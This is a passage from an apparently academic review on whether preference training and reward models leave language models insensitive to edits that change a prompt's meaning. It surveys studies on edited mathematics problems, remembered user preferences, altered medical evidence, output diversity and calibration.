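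The sibling effect could mean that a reward model partly scores the prompt instead of the response. But even a perfect scorer might show some effect on HelpSteer, where only one person rated each response. Each rating is therefore a noisy measure of quality, and the rating of a sibling (another response to the same prompt) gives extra information about how good the responses to that prompt tend to be.

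### Removing the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested whether four reward models for mathematics need the question to choose the best of several solutions. In one experiment, they deleted the question before scoring. In another, they shuffled the questions so that each solution appeared with the wrong question. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four sets of problems.

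| Reward model and number of solutions | No selection | Question shown | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, trained to score whole solutions, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, trained to score each step, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

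The reward models kept between 71% and 93% of the improvement from selection without the question, but both Llama models did worse than no selection when the question was wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is consistent, not whether it follows from the question.

The results show that a reward model can perform well without the question, but not that it ignores the question when it is there. A written solution usually repeats most of the problem. If it begins "Anna has 12 apples and gives away 5", the model can check the subtraction without seeing the question. Wrong questions make the model perform worse, which shows that it does use the question.

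Another test in the same study, closer to the Monday riddle, replaced the numbers in a question with random ones and left the solution unchanged. This changed the scores more than deleting the question did, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it had the largest effect of the three edits to the question. At least one reward model was therefore very sensitive to small edits that change the meaning. But the study measured only how much the scores changed, not whether a correct solution to the altered problem would now score higher than the old one. These reward models were also trained on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, not on preference pairs, so the results are only indirect evidence about the thesis.

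Reward models trained for general use appear to rely much more on the prompt. On HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared differences in score between responses to the same prompt with differences in human rating. The slope was 0.34 to 0.54 with the original prompts and −0.19 to 0.21 when a generic instruction replaced them. With the generic instruction, three of the six models no longer favoured the response that people had rated higher. This test differs from the mathematics experiment because it replaced the prompt instead of deleting it, and open-ended responses may reveal less about the question.

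More of the ranking remained on HelpSteer2, where all six slopes stayed positive under the generic instruction and Tulu 3's fell only from 0.30 to 0.23. The remaining slope roughly measures how well a model can recognise a good response from the response alone. This need not be a fault, as in the earlier example of correct spelling.

The researchers also estimated the prompt-free reward more directly, by fitting a formula to the scores of the same responses under their own prompts, other prompts and the generic instruction. Whether a response was scored under its own prompt affected the score 4 to 18 times as much as which response it was. The prompt-free reward is therefore small compared with the penalty for a wholly wrong prompt. But in preference training, both responses in a pair answer the given prompt, so neither receives that penalty. Their ranking depends on the prompt-free reward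 and the finer part of the interaction between prompt and response, and the estimate of 4 to 18 times does not measure how those two compare.

### Prompts that should reverse the ranking

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests this finer part. For each of its 1,097 items, language models wrote four responses to one task, varying in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model then wrote four prompts, each designed to make a different response the best one. In a task about defining armed robbery, a short, formal response suits a prompt for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a prompt for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, making twelve prompts per item.

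A reward model that ignored the prompt would always rank the four responses in the same order. For any two of them, it would be right under one prompt and wrong under the other, so its accuracy on pairs would be exactly 50%. It would pick the best of four 25% of the time. Zhou and Li tested 24 scoring set-ups, and the highest accuracies were 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on choosing among four.

If a model never ranks the two responses incorrectly under both prompts, an accuracy of 70% on pairs means that it ranks them correctly under both in only 40% of cases and scores the same response higher under both in the other 60%. The newer Skywork model from the mismatch tests had this accuracy, although it scored responses higher under their own prompt than under four random ones 99% of the time. Detecting that a response is off topic is evidently much easier than identifying which of two relevant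 responses a prompt calls for.

The weakest results came from DPO. Zhou and Li compared two models built on the same base, the Tulu 3 reward model and a Tulu 3 policy trained with DPO, using the policy's implicit reward as its score. The reward model was right on 62.68% of pairs and the DPO policy on 55.38%. By the same calculation, the reward model would favour the same response under both prompts in 75% of cases and the DPO policy in 89%. This fits the earlier argument that implicit rewards depend more on the particular tokens of a response, though the two models also differed in ways other than the form of their reward.

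Larger models did no better. Qwen3-235B, a general language model asked to rank all four responses at once, scored 69.77% on pairs, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. It was also far less stable, giving the same full ranking for all three wordings of a prompt in 16% of cases, compared with 58% for Skywork. A model that ignored the prompt would score 100% on this measure.

The benchmark tests differences in style, and its mathematics and programming items include only correct responses, so it does not measure how often a reward model would miss an edit that makes a correct answer wrong. Some apparent errors may also come from the benchmark, because language models wrote the prompts and did most of the checking, while people inspected a random 20% of the items.

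### Whether training on pairs is to blame

Released reward models differ in their data, size and base model, so comparing them cannot show what made some less sensitive to the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore trained their own, starting from Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and using the same 6,667 pairs of responses from HelpSteer2. They trained some on the pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss and others to predict the human rating of each response, which fixes the level of the scores under each prompt as well as the gap between them. They ran each kind of training five times at each size.

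The models trained on pairs had smaller mismatch margins than those trained on ratings, 2.00 against 2.75 at the larger size and 1.88 against 2.51 at the smaller. At each size, all five pairwise runs had smaller margins than any of the five rating runs. At the larger size, both kinds of model ranked responses to the same prompt with almost equal accuracy, about 75%, so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown the difference.

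This is the most direct evidence so far that the pairwise objective itself matters, but two details weaken it. The margin is measured against the overall spread of a model's scores, and pairwise training doesn't constrain the differences between prompts, which can widen that spread. At the larger size, the between-prompt share was 0.54 for pairwise training and 0.33 for ratings. Measured against only the spread within prompts, the margins become roughly 2.95 and 3.36, and the shortfall shrinks from 27% to 12%. The original gap of 0.75 also fell to 0.40 when both kinds of model used the training settings chosen for pairwise training.

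It is also unclear whether the advantage came from information about the prompts. In another set of runs, the researchers shuffled the average ratings between pairs, so the model learned the wrong general level for each prompt. The mismatch margin was 2.91 at the larger size, slightly higher than with the correct averages, but fell to 2.20 at the smaller size. No response appeared under two different prompts in these models' training data, and the researchers did not test the models on prompts that should reverse a ranking.

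### Preferences for length, and edited responses

The best-known preference that can operate regardless of the prompt is the one for longer responses. Xu and colleagues cite work by Singhal and colleagues that found a strong correlation between reward and response length. The correlation appears weaker in the six general-purpose models. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results on HelpSteer, length accounted for at most 12% of the variation in scores between responses to the same prompt. Preferring longer responses is a failure to read the prompt only if it persists when the prompt asks for a short one.

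Developers can try to reduce such a preference by adding counterfactual responses to the training data. For example, they might pad a good response with empty sentences and label the padded version as worse. This teaches the reward model not to reward padding, which reduces an unwanted part of the prompt-free reward. But like the revised answers of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, these pairs are limited because the prompt stays fixed. If most of the added pairs favour brevity, the model could learn to prefer short responses under every prompt.

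### From a faulty reward model to a faulty policy

A reward model that often misses a reversal gives poor guidance, but a policy trained with it may still behave well. The policy starts from a reference model that already uses the prompt, and the penalty for moving away from that model limits the damage. Suppose the reference model favours the right response by 100 to 1 under each of two prompts, and the reward model scores the two responses equally under both. The best policy then keeps the odds at 100 to 1, even though the reward model makes no use of the prompt. The same applies to the DPO model in RMGAP. Its implicit reward measures only what preference training changed, so that reward can be near random even if the policy responds correctly to both prompts.

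Zhou and Li did not train a policy with any of the reward models they tested, and they cite earlier evidence that a reward model with a better benchmark score does not always produce a better policy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did train policies, though to answer a different question. They used one reward model to select two sets of training data, the first by raw score and the second by score minus the average for each prompt. The two sets had fairly little in common, but a judging model did not distinguish between the policies trained on them with DPO. However, neither policy clearly outperformed its starting model, so the experiment may have been too weak to detect a real difference.

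## Tests of finished models on edited prompts

A policy trained with a faulty reward model is not necessarily faulty itself, so the thesis also needs evidence from finished models. The basic test is to edit a prompt so that the right answer changes, then count how often the model still gives the old answer. Many studies instead report a related measure, such as the fall in accuracy, which is a poorer measure of insensitivity because a model can get the edited prompt wrong without repeating its old answer.

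### Altered mathematics problems and puzzles

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote two edited versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of American school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students kept the edits as small as possible and made sure every edit changed the answer. The original method still solves the version with a simple edit, usually a change of numbers, but fails on the version with a hard edit.

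One original problem is to find the probability that three people picked at random from ten around a table sit in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. The probability falls to 1/36, because the second speaker is in the middle seat in only a third of the possible orders.

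The table gives the percentage of problems that five of the eighteen models solved.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

o1-mini solved 95% of the problems with simple edits, which is evidence against any general claim that finished models ignore small changes. The simple edits keep most of the original wording, and a model that always repeated the original answer would score zero on them.

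Every model did worse after the hard edits, but the edited problems are harder even for someone who has never seen the originals, so some of the new errors are unrelated to the old answer. Huang and colleagues therefore read a sample of 20 wrong solutions, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. In these cases the solution relied on a condition from the original problem that no longer held, or used the original method without checking that it still worked. With only 20 errors, the 40% figure is compatible with a true share between about 19% and 64%.

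A single attempt at the seating problem can mislead. In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the altered problem to the original one and answered 1/12. When the researchers ran the same prompt 20 times, the model was right half the time, and only 30% of its mistakes came from treating the problem as the original. A tester who ran the prompt once could have recorded the model as insensitive to the edit, sensitive to it, or bad at probability.

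A model may also detect an edit and then fail to act on it. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. One puzzle alters Fibonacci's problem about breeding rabbits by making the rabbits permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model (one trained to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers) concluded that the infertility must be temporary and calculated the usual Fibonacci numbers. In another case, the prompt stated that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, and the model treated this as a typo.

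The researchers had another language model judge whether the first fifteen paragraphs of each response took account of the altered condition, then calculated accuracy for only the responses that did. On altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct took account of the condition in 76% of responses and reached the correct answer in 59% of those. QwQ-32B, a related reasoning model, took account of it in 82% but reached the correct answer in only 49% of those. Taking account of the change was therefore not enough to ensure a correct answer, although some of the remaining errors may have been ordinary mistakes.

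Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of reasoning with reference solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the paragraphs were more similar to the original solution than to the altered one, then dropped sharply. This fits their account that reasoning drifts back to a familiar method. But the measure relies on text similarity, so it may also count paragraphs in which a model considers the familiar method and rejects it.

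### The same request in a new situation

The models in those mathematics tests date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models are much stronger at mathematics. The *PairPref* test of remembered preferences has results for eight models from 2026. In each of its 1,227 pairs, only the user's circumstances change.

In one pair, the remembered preference is for only hand-poured, single-origin coffee, and the user asks what to buy at a market stall. In the first situation, the user has plenty of credit on a wristband. In the second, the user has only enough for coffee from a self-service urn. Given four ready-made replies, Claude Opus 5 chose the right one each time. But when it wrote its own reply to the user who could afford only the urn, it advised skipping the urn and getting coffee at another shop later.

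The table compares choosing with writing, as percentages of pairs.

| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Used the preference in both written answers | Wrote suitable answers in both situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4 | 88.7 | 9.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5 | 83.6 | 10.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 71.0 | 17.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4 | 90.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9 | 75.1 | 18.3 |
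| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2 | 81.3 | 13.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1 | 81.2 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6 | 92.0 | 3.6 |

The middle column is the closest to a share of unchanged answers, though it records whether the answers used the preference, not whether they were identical. It may overstate the problem somewhat because the researchers left out pairs in which an answer covered both possibilities ("choose X if alone, but Y if with company"). These and the pairs with unusable outputs made up 6% to 18% of the total, and some of the excluded answers may have been sensible. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored the written answers.

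Misunderstanding the situation does not explain most of these failures. Among pairs for which a model had chosen suitable replies both times, it still used the preference in both written answers in 72% to 92% of cases. The written answers depended too little on the situation but strongly on the preference, so the models were not ignoring the whole prompt. Removing the remembered preferences lowered the average score for using the preference where it was suitable from between 78 and 88 out of 100 to between 11 and 16. An instruction explaining the difference between a true preference and an applicable one reduced GPT-6 Astra's use of the preference in both answers from 71% to 54%.

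Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, found a similar gap between choosing and writing replies when a user's preferences changed over several conversations. They first had three annotators judge each of 500 dialogues to check what people wanted. The annotators chose the reply that acted directly on the known preference 90% of the time when that preference was settled, 9% when later remarks had made it uncertain, and 6% when the user had revised it.

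The researchers then tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7. Given four replies, two of which were acceptable, the models picked an acceptable one in 90% of cases with settled preferences, 82% with uncertain ones and 84% with revised ones. When they wrote their own replies, 83%, 37% and 48% were acceptable, respectively. The models still mainly acted on the old preference in 59% of replies to users with uncertain preferences and 52% of replies to those with revised preferences, compared with 83% for settled preferences, so they did adjust, but not enough. When the prompt told them which approach to take, they took it 95% of the time.

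This gap is relevant to preference training because a model that can recognise the better of two responses may still not produce it. Similarly, the DPO loss can fall even if most of the probability moves to responses outside the training pairs. The comparison is inexact, since picking a lettered option is not the same as assigning a higher probability to a whole reply.

### Edited medical evidence and vital signs

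In some tests, it is unclear whether the answer should change. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, started with 203 questions about whether a treatment led to higher, lower or similar outcomes compared with an alternative, each accompanied by reports of clinical trials. They replaced the treatment throughout the question and reports with an invented word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a SIM card, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas.

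Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave largely the same answers as they had for the real treatment. Even when the models were instructed to be sceptical, the share of "uncertain" answers rose by less than 13 percentage points on average for every model. With the trial reports in the prompt, up to 80% of responses about toxic substances contained no sign that the model had noticed anything wrong.

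The researchers also measured the probability of each answer label before the model wrote anything. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the probabilities were spread across the labels when the prompt contained only the question. Adding the trial reports concentrated the probability on a single label and almost eliminated "uncertain". This effect was about as strong when an invented word or a poison replaced the original treatment, and the other models showed the same trend. Replacing the treatment therefore left both the answer and the confidence roughly the same.

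Whether this is prompt insensitivity depends on the task. Replacing the treatment with an invented word preserves the meaning if the model is summarising the trials, because the reported results are the same. But if the model is advising a patient, replacing a medicine with mustard gas clearly changes the meaning. Mo and colleagues decline to say how models should respond in every such case, and they count agreement with the original answer as adherence to the evidence, not as an error.

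Their results also show that the prompt strongly influenced the models' answers. Without the trial reports, the models were more likely to answer "uncertain" about the replacement treatments. In a case study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish the model's internal representations of medical treatments from those of everyday objects. After about six mentions of "toaster" in the altered trial reports, the classifier consistently identified the toaster as a treatment. Mentions scattered through random sentences from other trials did not have this effect. The supplied text overrode what the model had learned about toasters, which is the opposite of what happens in the riddle example.

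Models do respond to some clinical edits. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) changed one measurement at a time in admission notes for 1,001 intensive-care patients, for example raising a heart rate from 89 to 120 beats per minute. Eight models predicted whether the patient would die in hospital and which of four ranges the length of stay would fall into. The researchers used both the full notes and short templates with only demographic details and vital signs. The table gives averages over the eight models for changes to vital signs.

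| Prediction and type of note | Predicted label changed | Prediction moved in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Death, full note | 4.4% | 67.1% |
| Death, template | 21.9% | 87.9% |
| Length of stay, full note | 3.4% | 65.2% |
| Length of stay, template | 29.0% | 81.0% |

On the full notes, more than 95% of the labels stayed the same. This is not an error rate, because nobody knows what would have happened to a patient with the edited heart rate, and one abnormal reading doesn't necessarily make a likely survivor likely to die. The researchers could, however, check whether the predicted risk or length of stay rose when the reading became more severe and fell when it became less severe. It usually did, even though the label rarely changed. But for Phi4-14B and two other models, the predicted probability of death on full notes barely moved.

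Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the extra information in a full note dilutes the influence of the vital signs. Some dilution may be appropriate, because the rest of the note also contains evidence about how ill the patient is. Still, the contrast suggests that a model can respond to a fact in a short prompt and give the same fact much less weight in a long one.

### Separating a response to the edit from noise

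Models sometimes change their answers after harmless edits too, so a count of changed answers has to be compared with a baseline. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Compared to What?* with 919 medical examination cases. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they paraphrased a sentence instead. The difference was not statistically significant, though the first figure alone might have looked like evidence of gender bias.

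They then re-examined an earlier study of medical triage, which had concluded that models respond to a patient's gender and style of writing. Using 100 patient descriptions and two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, they tested how four edits affected three decisions, such as whether the patient could manage at home. The edits were swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding expressive language. With two models and five statistical measures, this made 120 tests. Only 5 showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, and all 5 involved expressive language and the smaller model.

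Each paraphrase changed about the same proportion of the text as the edit it was compared with. This matters because larger paraphrases changed more answers. The smaller model changed 6% of its answers on managing at home when paraphrases altered 5% of the text, and 14% when they altered 60%.

Those edits should not have affected the triage decisions, so the re-examination is mainly a warning against false reports of sensitivity. The same noise can hide insensitivity. Suppose a model changes its answer after 15% of meaning-changing edits and 14% of paraphrases. Nearly all of the 15% could come from the model's general instability rather than a response to the changed meaning.

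Running the same prompt several times shows how much the answers vary by chance, but it cannot replace a paraphrase as a control. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt and tested 24 combinations of edit, decision and model. In 14 of them, the edit had a larger effect than chance variation, but in 12 of those 14 the effect was no larger than that of a paraphrase.

The method can still detect a strong response. When the researchers swapped the gender terms and asked "Is this patient male?", the smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger in 96%. Both models responded to the swap when the question depended on it, although in the triage test they had shown no significant response beyond the effect of paraphrasing. A non-significant result does not prove that an edit has no effect, since the medical datasets were small and an imperfect paraphrase may itself change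 the meaning.

A sound test of insensitivity therefore needs an edit that has a verified effect on the right answer, a paraphrase that changes about as much text, and several runs of each prompt. The old answer's frequency can then serve as the main measure:

$$S = P(\text{old answer} \mid \text{paraphrase}) - P(\text{old answer} \mid \text{meaning-changing edit})$$

Suppose a model gives the old answer in 85% of runs after a paraphrase. If it still does so in 80% of runs after the meaning-changing edit, S is only 5 percentage points and the model is almost insensitive to the edit. If the old answer falls to 10%, S is 75 points and the model has responded to the edit, even if its new answers are often wrong. Researchers need to count correct new answers separately to distinguish a useful response from an erratic one. To test the claim about equal confidence, they must also compare probabilities,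 because the probability of an answer can fall from 95% to 85% while the model still gives the same answer.

Verifying the new right answer takes work, because language models often fail to write suitable edits. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models to make the smallest plausible change to a medical case that would make a different answer correct. One successful edit doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, which doubled the correct dose of heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded, as judged by language models without checks by clinicians. Jang and colleagues used a language model to propose altered mathematics problems, and kept only 84 of 1,100 after automatic and human checks. A benchmark that used such edits unchecked could record many correct answers as failures to respond to the edit.

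### Why a model might keep its old answer

Memorisation during earlier training is the explanation that competes most directly with preference training. *MATH-Perturb* offers some evidence for it. The paper edits problems from both the test set of MATH and the training set, which developers can use to train models. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 32% of the training-set problems before simple edits but only 7% after them. On test-set problems, it solved 5% before the edits and 8% after. A model that had memorised particular problems would produce this pattern even without preference training.

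Memorisation of particular problems explains less of the drop in accuracy for stronger models. After the hard edits, o1-mini's accuracy fell from 94% to 79% on problems from the training set and from 95% to 77% on problems from the test set. The model may have memorised general methods and then applied them too widely, which is closer to what Huang and colleagues describe. They also found that showing a model the original problem and its solution could make it do worse on the hard version, so an old solution can mislead a model even if the model hasn't memorised it.

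Memorisation is an even less likely explanation for the failures on *PairPref*, because another language model wrote the situations specifically for the benchmark. The information that the models overused was in the prompt. The same applies to the dialogues of Dey and colleagues.

Memorisation and preference training could also act together. Earlier training may make the horse answer likely for both the Friday and Monday riddles, and preference training on the Friday riddle may then make it even more likely for both. A test of the finished model would show only the combined effect.

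Weak reasoning probably accounts for part of the drop in accuracy on edited mathematics problems. After the hard edits, Llama 3.1 8B kept only 27% of its original accuracy, while o1-mini kept 83%. One would expect this gap if the edited problems were simply harder. Weak reasoning explains the failures on changed preferences less well, since the models usually recognised a suitable reply and could produce one when told which approach to take.

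Developers also train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which a program rewards a response if its final answer is correct. This training uses no preference pairs, so if it made models more rigid, pairwise comparison could not be the only cause of rigidity. The comparison by Jang and colleagues provides weak evidence that it does. Among responses that took account of the altered condition, the reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 49% of the AIME problems, compared with 59% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On the MATH problems, the figures were 48% and 56%. But the margins of error overlap, and the two models differ in more than this kind of training.

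The results of Huang and colleagues suggest the opposite. The hard edits lowered the accuracy of the two reasoning models in the table by 14 to 16 percentage points, and that of GPT-4o by 28. Memorisation accounted for a larger share of o1-mini's sampled errors than of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but o1-mini made far fewer errors. If the sampled shares held for all errors on the hard edits, memorisation would have made about 9% of o1-mini's answers wrong and 15% of Claude's.

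The choice of training prompts could still matter even if there were clear evidence that reasoning training increases rigidity. A program that checks answers would penalise the horse answer to the Monday riddle only if that riddle were among the training prompts. Training on checkable answers and training on preference pairs can both omit the altered prompts. If both produced the same fault, this omission would be the likely cause, and replacing pairwise comparisons with another kind of feedback would not supply the missing prompts.

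Tests of finished models can still rule out some versions of the thesis. The high scores on simply edited mathematics problems and the reactions to changed vital signs contradict the claim that today's training leaves models generally unresponsive to small changes in the prompt. The thesis therefore has to be about particular kinds of edit, and *PairPref* suggests one. If labellers mostly compare replies in situations where a user's stated preference applies, the reply that follows the preference will usually win, and the model will see few examples in which such a reply should lose. But this is a guess about training data that the benchmark did not examine, and ordinary fine-tuning on examples of helpful, personalised answers could also teach a model to follow preferences where they don't apply. To attribute this habit to preference training, researchers would need to show that the same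 model adapted better to the user's situation before that training.

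## Comparisons of models before and after preference training

Researchers can narrow down the cause by comparing checkpoints, copies of one model saved at different points in training. Checkpoints from before and after preference training share everything the model learned earlier, including any memorised riddles. If the later checkpoint responds less to edits to the prompt, earlier memorisation cannot be the whole explanation.

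Most comparisons isolate the effect of preference training less well than this. Developers often release only a base model, trained only to predict text, and a finished model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training on example answers), preference training and often reinforcement learning on checkable answers come between the two, so any of them could cause a difference. Even when developers release every intermediate checkpoint, each stage uses its own data, so a change during DPO may come from new responses rather than from the comparison of pairs. Preference training can also make responses longer or alter their style, which affects many automatic measures.

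### Variety across prompts

If a model ignored its prompts, its responses to different prompts would resemble one another. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, looked for this in 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models that summarised Reddit posts. They drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from an SFT model and from the RLHF model trained from it. Per-input diversity is the variety among the 16 summaries of one post, averaged over all posts. Across-input diversity takes only the first summary of each post and measures the variety of that collection:

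$$\text{AcrossInput}_D(\pi) = D\big(\{y_{1,1},\, y_{2,1},\, \dots,\, y_{N,1}\}\big)$$

Here y_{i,1} is the first response to prompt i, N is 500, and D is a measure of diversity. The researchers used three such measures, based on distinct word sequences, distance in meaning, and contradictions between summaries.

On the first two measures, RLHF greatly reduced per-input diversity and slightly reduced across-input diversity, while the third measure hardly changed. Kirk and colleagues took the small drop across inputs as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF makes a model's outputs more alike regardless of the prompt. The reward model alone did not explain the drop, because using it only to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries left across-input diversity the same or higher. In their first tests on instruction-following models, they found no meaningful differences in diversity.

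The two results for distance in meaning count against the thesis. The researchers represented each summary as a vector and measured diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs. On this measure, across-input diversity is the sum of the variation among responses to the same prompt (per-input diversity) and the variation between the average responses to different prompts. Subtracting per-input diversity leaves the part that comes from the prompts. To take invented figures, if the per-input and across-input scores were 0.45 and 0.78 before RLHF, and 0.25 and 0.76 after it, the part that comes from the prompts would have risen from 0.33 to 0.51. A large fall in the first score and a small fall in the second always produce such a rise. After RLHF, then, the summaries depended more on the post by this measure, because the model varied less by chance.

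Neither kind of diversity measures whether a small edit to the prompt changes the model's output. Summaries of 500 unrelated posts will differ even if the model would ignore a changed number in any one of them. A stock opening phrase would lower across-input diversity without removing any detail of the post from the summary.

Later work has concentrated on when in training variety disappears. It mostly compares responses to a single prompt, so it does not replicate the earlier result on variety across inputs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models, whose developers release a checkpoint after each stage. The Think version learned from long chains of reasoning by two teacher models, while the Instruct version learned from more varied sources. A third version, RL-Zero, skipped SFT and DPO. The table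 shows how each stage changed diversity of meaning, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

SFT accounted for the largest loss of variety in both versions that used it, while DPO had a large effect in only one. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data influence the stage at which the loss occurs. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) also found that responses to open-ended requests were already very similar after SFT. Training on preference pairs is therefore not the only kind of training that reduces variety.

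*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced the number of different answers a model gave, even to questions it had not solved. The paper attributes this to the model concentrating its answers on solved questions, with the narrowing then spreading to the others. This supports a step the thesis requires, that the effects of training carry over from some prompts to others, though the training here did not use preference pairs.

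### Adapting to examples in the prompt

A more direct test gives the model new information and checks whether its predictions change. For example, a prompt might contain one person's answers to several survey questions, and the model has to predict that person's next answer, even if most people would answer differently. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) call the ability to do this in-context steerability. They compared the base and finished versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, scoring each finished model on whichever of three prompt formats suited it best.

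Accuracy fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons, did not change significantly in 33 and rose in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, also with examples in the prompt, it fell in only 2 of 24 comparisons and rose in 8. The published counts leave out one comparison in each set. Finished models could therefore still use examples to recognise a familiar task, but often did worse when the examples had to override patterns learned in training.

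Accuracy does not always drop much. On the five multiple-choice tasks that Sorensen and colleagues reserved for testing, the three models averaged 42.6% before the later training and 42.7% after it. The probabilities changed much more. When Gemma predicted people's answers to a survey of values, its accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but its average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. That is equivalent to the probability it gave to the person's actual answer falling from about 22% to under 2%. Llama's loss on the same task rose only from 1.57 to 1.76.

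A model with a higher loss may still learn as much from the examples. Sorensen and colleagues averaged the loss over prompts with different numbers of examples, so the figure combines how well a model predicts at the start with how much it improves as examples accumulate. A model whose loss falls from 5 to 4 has a higher average loss than one whose loss falls from 2 to 1, but it improves by the same amount. A uniform increase in confidence could also raise the loss without changing which answer the model ranks first. But such an increase could not explain the 35 significant falls in accuracy, so some steerability seems to have been lost.

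The comparison does not show that preference training caused this loss, because it covers all the training between the base and finished models. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that later training may create expectations too strong for examples in the prompt to override, or may focus too heavily on tasks with one correct answer.

Spectrum Tuning, the proposed remedy, is a form of supervised training in which each sequence contains many examples from one person or source, so the best prediction depends on the earlier examples. It lowered the loss of base models in 14 of 15 comparisons on the held-out multiple-choice tasks. It also reduced the average loss of finished models from 2.62 to 1.08 times that of the standard Spectrum-Tuned models. The finished models could therefore relearn to adapt when trained on suitable data. However, Spectrum-Tuned models generally do worse than ordinary finished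 models on standard tests of ability.

### Why confidence can rise

Sorensen and colleagues also measured calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. They sorted predictions into ten groups by confidence, measured the gap between the two in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A perfectly calibrated model would score zero. The table shows their results averaged over the five reserved tasks.

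| Model | Base | Finished | Base plus Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.039 | 0.218 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.035 | 0.183 | 0.032 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.032 |

The finished versions of Gemma and Qwen were worse calibrated than their base versions on all five tasks, but the finished Llama was better calibrated than its base version on four. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) note in *ECHO* that Llama 3's developers used repeated rounds of preference training. Such training therefore does not always leave a model badly calibrated.

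Mathematically, though, we should expect overconfidence even from a model that uses its prompts well. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that RLHF and DPO greatly over-represent the majority preference when people disagree. Suppose 60% of judges prefer y1 to y2 and the reference model finds them equally likely. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of y1 by about 58, so the optimal policy chooses y1 over y2 98% of the time.

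Suppose that 90% of judges prefer y1 under the original prompt. The best policy then gives y1 almost 100% of the time. If an edit to the prompt reduces support for y1 to 60%, the policy still gives y1 98% of the time, so the model looks almost as confident as before. But if the edit reduces support to 40%, the policy gives y1 only 2% of the time. Extreme confidence can therefore hide the effect of an edit that weakens judges' preference for an answer and exaggerate the effect of one that reverses it.

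Judges may also prefer familiar responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour responses a base model finds more likely, even among equally correct ones. Suppose this adds α log π_ref(y | x) to the reward, where α is the strength of the preference. With no other reward, the best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}$$

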